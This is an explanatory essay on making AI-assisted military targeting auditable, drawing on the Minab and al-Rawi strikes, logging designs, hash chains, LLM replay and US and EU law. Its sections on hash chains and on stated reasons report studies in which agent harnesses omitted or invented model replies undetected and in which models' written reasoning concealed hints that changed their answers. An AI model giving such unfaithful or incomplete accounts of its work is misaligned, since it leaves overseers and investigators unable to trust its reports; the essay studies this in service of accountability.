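An American air strike in Iraq in February 2024 hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student standing a few metres away. CENTCOM first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those that a US official had credited partly to Project Maven's algorithms. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes an expert saying the second answer raised "every red flag I can think of".

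Both answers can be true, but only if finding "no indication" of AI is weak evidence that none was used. If the strike's file had no place to record the use of software, investigators would have found no indication of AI whether or not anyone had used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

A target's record therefore needs a field naming every program that handled the target. The system should fill in this field automatically and write "none" if no program took part, because a blank could also mean that nobody made a record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in the logs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. A step missing from the log may never have happened or may have gone unrecorded, so the paper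 suggests explicitly marking where each phase begins and ends.

The US already does part of this. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. But that label is attached to a report. If an analyst copies coordinates from the report into a target file without the label, nobody investigating the strike will see it.

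Even a completed field would not have settled whether AI made an error in al-Rawi's case. The military accepts that it killed him unintentionally, but the car may have been the intended target and Maven may have found it correctly. Maven would then be a but-for cause of his death without having made a mistake, as the audio tool was in the strike on Ibrahim Biari. Investigators would also need evidence from the ground. Most local sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, although Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes one that listed him among a militia's "martyrs".

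### What the log should contain

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log leaves out, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, ten thousand entries about approvals won't show whether an officer could see how old a record was, unless some entry describes the display. The earlier cases suggest which fields matter.

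| What to record | A question left open, at least to the public, without it |
|---|---|
| Every data source, with the date of the information and of its last review | Minab: did an age warning appear on this building's entry? |
| Software and model versions | Gaza: which program, if any, marked a particular man? |
| Settings, who chose them and why | Patriot, 2003: who chose such broad criteria for a missile? |
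| The full prompt and the documents supplied with it | Minab: did Claude summarise this file? |
| The output, with its score or confidence | Gaza: what was the man's score, and what was the threshold that day? |
| Options that the system held but did not display | Minab: did Maven hold any sign that the building was a school? |
| What each screen displayed, and for how long | Vincennes: what had the captain selected? |
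| Searches, edits, objections and approvals | Kunduz: did anyone at Bagram search the no-strike list? |
| Later corrections to the data, with the old version kept | Minab: which offices could see the analyst's note from 2019? |

Options that the system considered but did not display are easy to overlook. Suppose an image classifier gives a building a 55% chance of being a barracks and a 40% chance of being a clinic, but the screen shows only "barracks". If the log recorded only what was on the screen, the officer's trust would look reasonable and investigators would miss the fault in the display.

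A targeting system would have to keep a history of its settings. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and waivers alongside the technical changes they permitted. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a hospital group finds that patients missed follow-up care after doctors used a program to draft their notes. Its investigators need to know which version was running, how the settings had changed, and how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. An inquiry into a strike would similarly need to know how often analysts accepted the system's output with hardly any changes.

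The system should also tie each approval to exactly what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a document outside a firm after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the firm's authorisation server has no permission naming that recipient and that document. In a targeting system, the approval should name the coordinates, the weapon and the version of the file. If someone later moves the aim point by 300 metres, investigators can see that the commander never approved the new one.

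Existing designs cover much of this list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design that records eight things about each action, including the data consulted, the rules checked, the message the approver saw and the command that ran. It has no field for how long a screen was open or for rejected options. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares published formats for logging decisions and finds none that combines the context and logic of a decision with human overrides, data quality and timing. A military could therefore take most of what it needs from existing designs, but would have to combine them itself.

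A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require records of "decision logic". For a system like Patriot, engineers could store the rules, but for a learned model they would have to store the model itself.

### The clinic strike as a log

Take the version of the clinic case in which the commander signs from the ranked list before the analyst's endorsement reaches him. With invented details added, the log might look like this:

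| Time | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five years earlier | Analyst enters the building as "barracks" (version 3 of the record), citing an image from that week | Was the label right when it was made? |
| Three months earlier | Supervisor switches off the warning for records over three years old, giving the reason "too many alerts" | Is it fair to compare the ranking with one that flagged old records? |
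| 08:50 | Ranking program 4.2 reads version 3 and ranks the building 14th of 900 | Did the software pass on the old label or create a new error? |
| 09:05 | Top 50 appears on the commander's screen, without the age of each record | Could he have noticed that the record was old? |
| 09:12 | Commander approves the target without opening its file | Did he have anything except the ranking? |
| 09:19 | Analyst opens the file for 40 seconds but does not open last month's satellite image | Did she add any information of her own? |
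| 09:20 | Her endorsement reaches the commander's screen | Did it arrive too late to be a cause? |
| 11:05 | Aircraft strikes the approved coordinates | Did the crew hit what he had approved? |
| Next day | Database office changes the label to "clinic" in version 4 and keeps version 3 | What was in the database before the strike? |

With this log, an investigator could trace the wrong label to the database, rule out the endorsement as a cause and identify who had switched off the warning. If the log is complete, the five-year gap in the building's history would also be evidence that nobody reviewed it during those years.

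Determining whether the commander would have approved the building at rank 60 is harder and requires the logs of his other decisions. Suppose that in his last 300 decisions he approved every target in the top 50 without opening a file, and approved lower-ranked targets only when an analyst had endorsed them. Either a top-50 rank or an analyst's endorsement was then enough for him, so the ranking probably fails the but-for test, though it still counts as a cause under the NESS test.

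### How to make tampering visible

The people who run a system may also have the most to lose from what its log shows. Engineers can use hashes to make changes to the log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from an entry. In a hash chain, the formula also takes in the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

In a simplified example, each entry's fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3 (starting from 0), adding the new entry and dividing by 97. The original log records the approval at 09:12, the 40-second review and the strike at 11:05. In the forged log, someone has changed the review time to ten minutes.

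| Entry | True log | Fingerprint | Forged log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of approval | 912 | 39 | 912 | 39 |
| Seconds of review | 40 | 60 | 600 | 38 |
| Time of strike | 1105 | 24 | 1105 | 55 |

If the forger changes only the 40, the stored fingerprint of 60 no longer matches the entry. If he also recalculates everything after it, the chain is consistent again but ends in 55 instead of 24. An investigator can catch this only if someone beyond the forger's reach wrote down the 24 on the day. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes this kind of chain for AI agents and also relies on an outside copy of the latest fingerprint to detect a rewrite of the whole log.

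The toy formula is easy to cheat, because a 137-second review would also give 60. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. They made one harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain passed the check all 28 times. Another widely used harness, without interference, rejected a reply from the model in 19 of its 28 runs in one set and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

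Comparing records with a separate ledger exposed alterations far better than careful reading did. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and had three people read every copy. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with a ledger kept outside the harness caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

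Other computers involved in targeting can keep a second record to check against the targeting log. The server that supplies satellite images can record each request, and the aircraft's computer can record the coordinates it received. If the targeting log shows that the analyst opened last month's image but the image server has no record of that request, at least one of the two records is wrong.

Zhao shows that proving a claim takes more evidence than disproving one. Suppose a ministry states that a person approved every strike in March. An auditor can refute this by finding one strike in the aircraft's records that is missing from a complete log of approvals. To confirm it, the auditor needs independent evidence of every strike that month.

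### Clocks, storage and an outside copy

In the clinic log, the commander signed eight minutes before the endorsement arrived. If his terminal was running ten minutes slow, he actually signed at 09:22, after it arrived, and an investigator could no longer rule out the endorsement as a cause. Accounts of the Tornado shoot-down also disagree about how long the crew had. Each machine should therefore regularly record how far its clock differs from a common reference, and number its entries in order. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for recording the runs of AI agents, also adds a time stamp from a trusted outside service.

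A targeting system should keep its data for longer than a flight recorder does. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which proposes an "ethical black box" for robots, reports that flight recorders save the latest 17 to 25 hours and that a car's recorder may save only 30 seconds. That is usually enough to investigate a crash, but not to trace a false label that is years old, like the one at Minab. The system should keep the history of each database entry for as long as anyone might use the entry, and then long enough for an inquiry. If officials have to destroy sensitive contents sooner, they can follow *aiAuthZ*, which erases old contents but keeps their fingerprints so that an auditor can still check the chain of records.

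Someone outside the chain of command needs to hold a copy of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an operator-run log may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Seyedkazemi Ardebili similarly admits that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, which no later check will detect. An inspector general could receive the log's fingerprints every few minutes and a sealed copy of its contents every day, so that no command would control the evidence about its own conduct, as CENTCOM has controlled the Minab report. Shorter intervals would leave less time to rewrite entries unnoticed.

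### Replaying the software

With a good log, engineers can rerun the same version of the software on the recorded inputs. In the clinic case, they would first change nothing and check that the building again ranks 14th. They would then switch the age warning back on, or change the label to "clinic", and see what the program does. Volvo and Uber did much the same after the crash in Tempe.

A targeting system would have to record the inputs the software used at the time. A query to the live database a year later could return a corrected label, making it appear that the software never made the recommendation. Investigators would also need the model that was in use then. The Pentagon has already barred the supplier of one language model in Maven, so a contract would have to guarantee that investigators can run a model after the military stops using it.

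Language models are harder to replay, because they normally choose each word partly at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely word. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one prompt, sent to a model 1,000 times at that setting, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight gave it as "New York City".

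The same input can produce different answers because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number may leave 0 instead of 0.1. A tiny difference can change which word the system chooses, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. An inquiry therefore could not reproduce the original conditions just by fixing the "seed" that starts the random numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of words but not these differences in arithmetic.

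Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem and describes a method that takes less computation and enforces repetition only for the requests that need it. A military could reserve this method for summaries that go into target files.

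Without such a fix, engineers can replay a request many times and report how often an error occurs. If a summary leaves out the warning "image five years old" in 300 of 1,000 replays, the omission was a foreseeable fault of the system. The log is still the only evidence of what the officer read that morning. Replay is least dependable when the model's choice between words is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run differences hardly matter when a word's probability is near 0 or 1, but are significant between about 0.2 and 0.8.

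Replay can also mislead when a program works in several steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, analyses a chain in which one step retrieves a fact, a later step usually copies it, and the result depends equally on both. Two other steps have no effect on the result. If an engineer changes one of these before the retrieval and reruns everything after it, the retrieval may also come out differently. On average, the step with no effect then appears to matter exactly as much as the retrieval.

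The log must contain the random numbers from the original run so that engineers can reuse them when they change a step and rerun the system. Changing a useless step then has no effect, but changing an important step can also seem to have none. Suppose half of a target's score comes from the database label and half from a language model's summary, which contradicts the label one time in ten. In a run where they disagree, the label "barracks" adds half a point and the summary, which wrongly describes a clinic, adds nothing. If an engineer changes the label to "clinic" and the summary errs in the same way, the summary now describes a barracks and adds the half point instead. The score stays the same even though the label directly affects it. Engineers would see this effect only if they also changed the label while holding the summary fixed.

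Stored model responses are not always enough to complete a replay. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system could supply them in all ten test scenarios without calling the live model, but only two of ten workloads that used other tools ran to the end, because the system did not also supply the tools' stored responses. Even a complete replay only repeats what the model wrote, so engineers need the model itself to find out what it would have written about a correctly labelled clinic.

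### Stated reasons and private thoughts

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer may leave out what actually changed the answer, so asking the software for its reasons may not be enough. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, slipped hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the figure was below 20%.

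These tests used exam questions with planted hints, so the rates may not carry over to target files, but an inquiry shouldn't assume that a system's written reason is the real one. Suppose a summary recommends a building as a target because of "repeated vehicle movements". Engineers can remove the vehicle data and replay the request several times. If the recommendation stays the same in nearly every replay, the vehicle data probably wasn't needed to produce it.

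Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because some suppliers forbid customers to record it. A targeting system should record that reasoning whenever the officer could read it. Even a false explanation can persuade someone, so investigators need to see the text.

No log can show what a person thought. Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that even complete records cannot establish. The clinic log shows that the analyst had the file open for 40 seconds, which limits how much she could have read, but she might have spent 30 of those seconds talking to a colleague. Investigators also cannot rerun the commander's decision to test what influenced it.

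Investigators will still need interviews, preferably with the log in front of them. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers investigated it, comparing the witnesses' accounts with data from the robot's black box.

A targeting system could also collect better evidence of officers' judgement before any error occurs. For one in 20 targets, chosen at random, the software could ask officers for their own answer before it displays a recommendation, as the aircraft and drone experiments did. Investigators would then know how often an officer changed her mind after seeing a recommendation, though not whether she did so on the night in question.

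### Cost, speed, capture and box-ticking

Writing the entries takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes for each event. At 1,000 events a target, a log would add about a twentieth of a second and half a megabyte per target, or about 7 gigabytes for the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The images, database versions and old models would need far more space, and someone would have to connect the log to the military's ageing target databases.

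Record-keeping may also be slow in large systems. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent records from 314 machines to one part of NovaFabric, it lost none but could accept only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% took around 27 seconds or longer. Software that waited for each record to arrive would be too slow for air defence, so a targeting system should store records locally and send them on afterwards.

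Automatic entries would need no time from commanders, who may object that they have none to spare. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation that he can't fully audit. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and recording them securely added about 8 milliseconds. Typed reasons do take time, so crews under attack should give them afterwards, and the log should mark them as late.

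It is harder to decide what a system should do when its recorder fails. In 1991, American commanders feared that recorders would shut down their Patriot missile systems. An air-defence battery should keep working and note the gap in its log, but a strike planned days ahead can wait until someone repairs the recorder.

Enemy capture of a targeting log is a serious risk, since the log would reveal sources, methods and future targets. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key and chain only the events' fingerprints and a few basic details. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. But the keys come from a master secret, and anyone who obtains the intermediate key for a batch can read the whole batch. Units near the front should therefore hold as few keys as possible and send their logs to the rear.

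The design also publishes fingerprints on a public blockchain, so that parties with no custodian they all trust can check them. A military that has agreed on an inspector general as custodian doesn't need this. If it published a fingerprint after every hundred events, outsiders could also tell from the timing when its headquarters was busy.

The strongest objection to detailed logging is that people will act to make the log look good. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that targeting already meets the formal requirement for a person in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine that person's oversight. A detailed log could make this worse. If analysts hear that inquiries look at review times, they can leave each file open for ten minutes while they do something else. Officers may also paste the same reason into every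 approval, or stop writing down doubts that could later count against a colleague.

Automatically recording when analysts open an image, zoom in or search the no-strike list would help more than adding boxes to tick, because those actions take more effort to fake. Supervisors could also mix files with known errors into the queue and stop those files before they reach an aircraft. If analysts catch only 3 of 20 such files, their approvals are weak evidence that they check files, however long they keep them open. The planted files would have to closely resemble real ones, or analysts would learn to spot them and take care only with those.

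## Which rules require records, and who may read them

Engineers could build a log like the one for the clinic strike with existing technology, but no published rule appears to require a military to keep one. Under American policy, systems should be auditable, but the policy doesn't list what to record about each strike. The European Union has the most detailed logging law, but it exempts the military.

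| Rule | Does it cover software that recommends targets? | Records it requires | For how long | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Yes | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | Not stated | Pentagon staff |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon | Evidence for tests and senior reviews | Not stated | Pentagon reviewers |
| Instruction 3000.17 (2023) | Indirectly, since it covers civilian harm from any strike | Harm assessments | Left to general records rules | Commanders and Pentagon officials |
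| Federal Records Act | Yes, when staff rely on it for official business | Records of that use | Schedules approved by the National Archives | Congress and inspectors general; the public, apart from secrets |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No | Automatic logs of high-risk civilian systems | At least six months | National regulators |
| NATO AI principles (2021) | Yes | Nothing specific | Not stated | Nobody outside the alliance |
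| UK defence AI directive, JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Documentation through a system's life | No period apparent for strike logs | Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes | Auditable methods and documents | Not stated | Each state's own defence staff |

### American rules in force

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, "traceable", calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This wording covers how engineers build a system more than how officers use it. The ranking program in the clinic case could have perfect design documents and still keep no record that it ranked the building 14th.

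Directive 3000.09 requires stricter reviews but focuses on autonomous weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It addresses systems such as a Patriot battery that fires unless someone stops it, but not Maven, because a person approves each target. Software therefore falls outside the strictest rule when a person must approve each target, even if that person looks at the file for only 20 seconds.

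Federal records law covers more than either policy. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), the National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. On that reading, an AI summary that helped an officer approve a strike is a federal record. But agencies decide for themselves when a use is only for personal convenience. An officer who asks a chatbot to shorten a long target file might well consider that personal convenience, and he would have to decide before anyone knew the strike had gone wrong.

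The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels AI-generated products, which helps at an earlier stage. But the label doesn't have to be included when the information is added to a target file, and it may not appear on a report that an analyst wrote with AI help.

A 2024 presidential memorandum on national-security AI, NSM-25, added whistleblower protections, evaluations and training. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* calls the memorandum's fate uncertain and notes that it gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive the safeguards. Defense Secretary Hegseth has promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and create an "AI-first" force.

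Instruction 3000.17, on civilian harm, still formally applies, but the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department has lost many of the people who would carry it out. The administration also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff to reduce civilian deaths. To do so, it needs Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). These cuts matter even if the logs are perfect, because someone has to examine them after a strike.

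### What the 2027 defence bill might add

The annual defence bill could close part of the gap. The House version would make the Pentagon update its policy on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force and include requirements for auditability, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. That wording covers Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change".

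The same bill would create a framework for deploying new AI models quickly. The two aims are compatible only if someone keeps the old models so that investigators can rerun them.

The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It covers AI used in targeting and would create a repository of system failures. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). No final version appears to have become law by early December.

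Two bills describe the records in more detail. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require systems to keep target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists target recommendation as a high-consequence use. A senior official could not approve such a system for operations until its logging and record retention were good enough for an investigation. This is the better mechanism because it stops a system without a log from entering service. Neither bill sets a retention period or mentions recording what the screen displayed.

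The reporting duties also differ. Gillibrand's proposal would give contractors 72 hours to report stolen model weights or poisoned data, and seven days to report dangerous new model behaviour. A model that repeated an old label unchanged would probably trigger neither deadline. Kelly's repository comes closer to covering that kind of error, since it includes any case in which AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired.

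Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills and finds that none covers reviews or investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The bills focus on the decision to use force and contain little about the target development before it. A log that began with the final approval would not record an earlier error, such as the old label at Minab.

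### European law, alliances and standards

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the supplier and the user must keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match. After a serious incident, the supplier must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

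These records would be useful to an air force inquiry, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore require police to record who confirmed a facial recognition match, but not an air force that used its system only to identify bombing targets. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

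Cost is a weaker objection to military logging when a company that sells similar software to European police will have to build the logging anyway. But a six-month retention period would be far too short for a target database, since the analyst's note about the Minab school was almost seven years old.

NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in 2025, includes "explainability and traceability" in its AI principles. Britain's JSP 936 goes further by making named officials responsible for AI risks. The 2023 Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for systems that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The declaration is not binding and gives outsiders no right of access.

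The documents from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, are no stricter. The 2024 blueprint at least mentions decision-support systems and says that staff should be able to trace their outputs. At the 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of 85 countries signed the closing document, but the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly resolved in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and a year later it passed a resolution arranging informal talks in Geneva, but neither resolution requires records.

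Technical standards add some detail. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, includes a control on event logs. A more specific standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has been in preparation. IEEE 7001 grades how transparent an autonomous system is to different groups, including accident investigators. These standards are voluntary, so a military would have to write them into its contracts to make them binding.

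### Who can get at the records

If a targeting system did keep a full log, the command that carried out the strike could read it, and so could an investigator appointed by that command. Almost everyone else would face an obstacle to reading it.

Classification keeps the public and most courts from reading the records. By law, the defence secretary may also block an inquiry by the Pentagon's own inspector general if it needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though he must give Congress his reasons. A safety board can see more, but its analysis stays privileged.

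The families of the dead can't rely on lawsuits to obtain records either. The Benavides lawsuit eventually led to the recovery of data that Tesla had said it did not have. But when relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis, a federal appeals court held in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) that the law did not allow such claims over combat, even against the manufacturers. The case therefore ended before a court could have ordered the companies to disclose their records.

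Contractors have other protections. Freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, and Gillibrand's bill would protect them in incident reports. The government can also agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. No public document appears to show whether Maven's suppliers have such an indemnity. If they do, a faulty product would cost them less, and they would have less reason to pay for evidence about it.

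Another defence helps investigators because it gives a careful company reason to put its warnings in writing. A contractor can escape liability for a design that the government approved, but only if it warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. An inquiry should therefore ask for any written warning from Palantir to the Pentagon that Maven did not check the age of target data.

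The supplier of a model may know very little about its use, because on a classified network the customer normally holds the requests and answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). He also said that any use at Minab would not have crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Without records of the strike, he could base that claim only on how the military is supposed to work. Microsoft was in a similar position when it reviewed its services to the Israeli military.

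### What Congress asked in 2026

More than 160 members of Congress have demanded answers about Minab, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group. Officials have mostly answered that the investigation is still open. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report. In June, the Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the Minab report and two others on civilian harm in Yemen. Later that month, Amnesty International USA reports, President Trump said the investigation was still open and the strike was not "on purpose". He referred questions to Hegseth, who had also been saying that the investigation was open.

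In September the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine reported AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Besides Minab, they named a planned interception at sea that the military reportedly called off after discovering false AI-generated intelligence. Unrestricted access is important because the secretary has the power to block the Pentagon's inspector general.

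In October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, then wrote to the White House asking for a briefing by 11 November on its rules for keeping AI requests and outputs. Their main concern was Trump's reported use of the chatbot Grok, but they also cited the school and the ship as AI misuse (Wilkinson). For the school, that claim goes further than the evidence. Still, they were right to ask about retention early, because a later inquiry can't recover records that were never kept.

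No public reply to either letter appears to have explained AI's role at Minab. In November the Pentagon declined to say who runs the Maven programme, after its AI office had removed most of its leaders from its website (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office now has "Super Intelligence" in its name because a September order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", so future records requests should cover both terms.

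### Testing the case for secrecy

Militaries have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. An enemy who knows which features a program looks for can disguise a launcher or make a decoy. A log may reveal an informer, an intercepted phone or the next day's targets. Witnesses may speak less freely if they expect their words to be published.

Earlier inquiries published a great deal despite these risks. The public record of the Vincennes case includes what the ship's consoles displayed and the speeds at which Aegis automatically marked an aircraft as an assumed enemy, although the Navy would keep using Aegis for many years. GAO published the Patriot clock error, with the arithmetic, about a year after the Dhahran attack. By then the Army had corrected the software, so an enemy could do little with the information. The British summary of the Tornado case described the missile criteria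 as too broad but did not print them, which seems a reasonable limit on disclosure.

By that standard, the Pentagon could publish much of what matters about Minab, including how old the label was, whether a warning appeared, who dismissed it and whether Maven recommended the building. Iran might respond by hiding equipment in converted buildings, but it can already read in the press that American target data are sometimes old.

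The Pentagon has also disclosed its use of AI when it chose to. Just Security reports that in June, in a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath that a government version of the company's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. A total for a whole campaign reveals less than the file on one target. Even so, if the Pentagon can safely name a model that contributed to those strikes in open court, it is hard to see why it can't safely say whether any model was used in the school's case.

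### The main proposals

Independent investigators with security clearance, such as an inspector general with guaranteed access or a permanent board like the NTSB, could read the full log and publish an unclassified version. This would address a weakness in both the Kunduz and Minab cases, where the command under investigation controls the findings. It would work only if Congress limited the defence secretary's power to block an inquiry and the investigators included people who can replay software.

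A 2017 law requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. Congress could also require the report to state which programs handled the target in each incident. This is the easiest reform, and it would have prevented the two conflicting answers about the student killed in Iraq. But it would show only that a program was involved, not that it contributed to the error, and newspapers might take a mention of Maven to mean that AI was at fault.

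Contracts could preserve evidence by requiring suppliers to keep old model versions, deliver logs in a standard format and let cleared investigators examine the code. The Pentagon already shows contractors privileged safety findings under nondisclosure agreements, and suppliers could show investigators their code under similar agreements. Congress would probably have to impose these terms, because suppliers are unlikely to insist on them. When Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's rejection of its proposed safeguards, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and signed with OpenAI (Just Security).

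**A duty to verify the software.** Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that the duty to verify a target now includes checking the systems that process the intelligence. She points out that commanders have always had to judge whether their information is reliable, and that software now shapes much of it. The argument is sound, but a commander with hundreds of targets can't test a model before each strike. The duty makes more sense for the force as a whole, which can measure a system's error rates before using it and check that old data trigger a warning. An inquiry could then ask for the test results and treat their absence as a finding.

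**Compensation without proof of fault.** Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls for full reparation for Minab. Under international law, reparation is owed for a violation, so families would have to wait for someone to establish one using evidence they can't see. They would not have to wait if payment required only proof that an American weapon killed a civilian. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, or about $249,000 for each victim. After Kunduz, the U.S. military paid about $6,000 for each death. At the Flight 655 rate, not adjusted for inflation, compensation for the 156 deaths that Minab's prosecutor counted would total about $39 million, or 3% of the ceiling on the Maven contract.

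A government might pay families in order to close the matter. A scheme could guard against this by letting families accept the money without giving up other claims, and by requiring the military to preserve its records until an investigator has read them.
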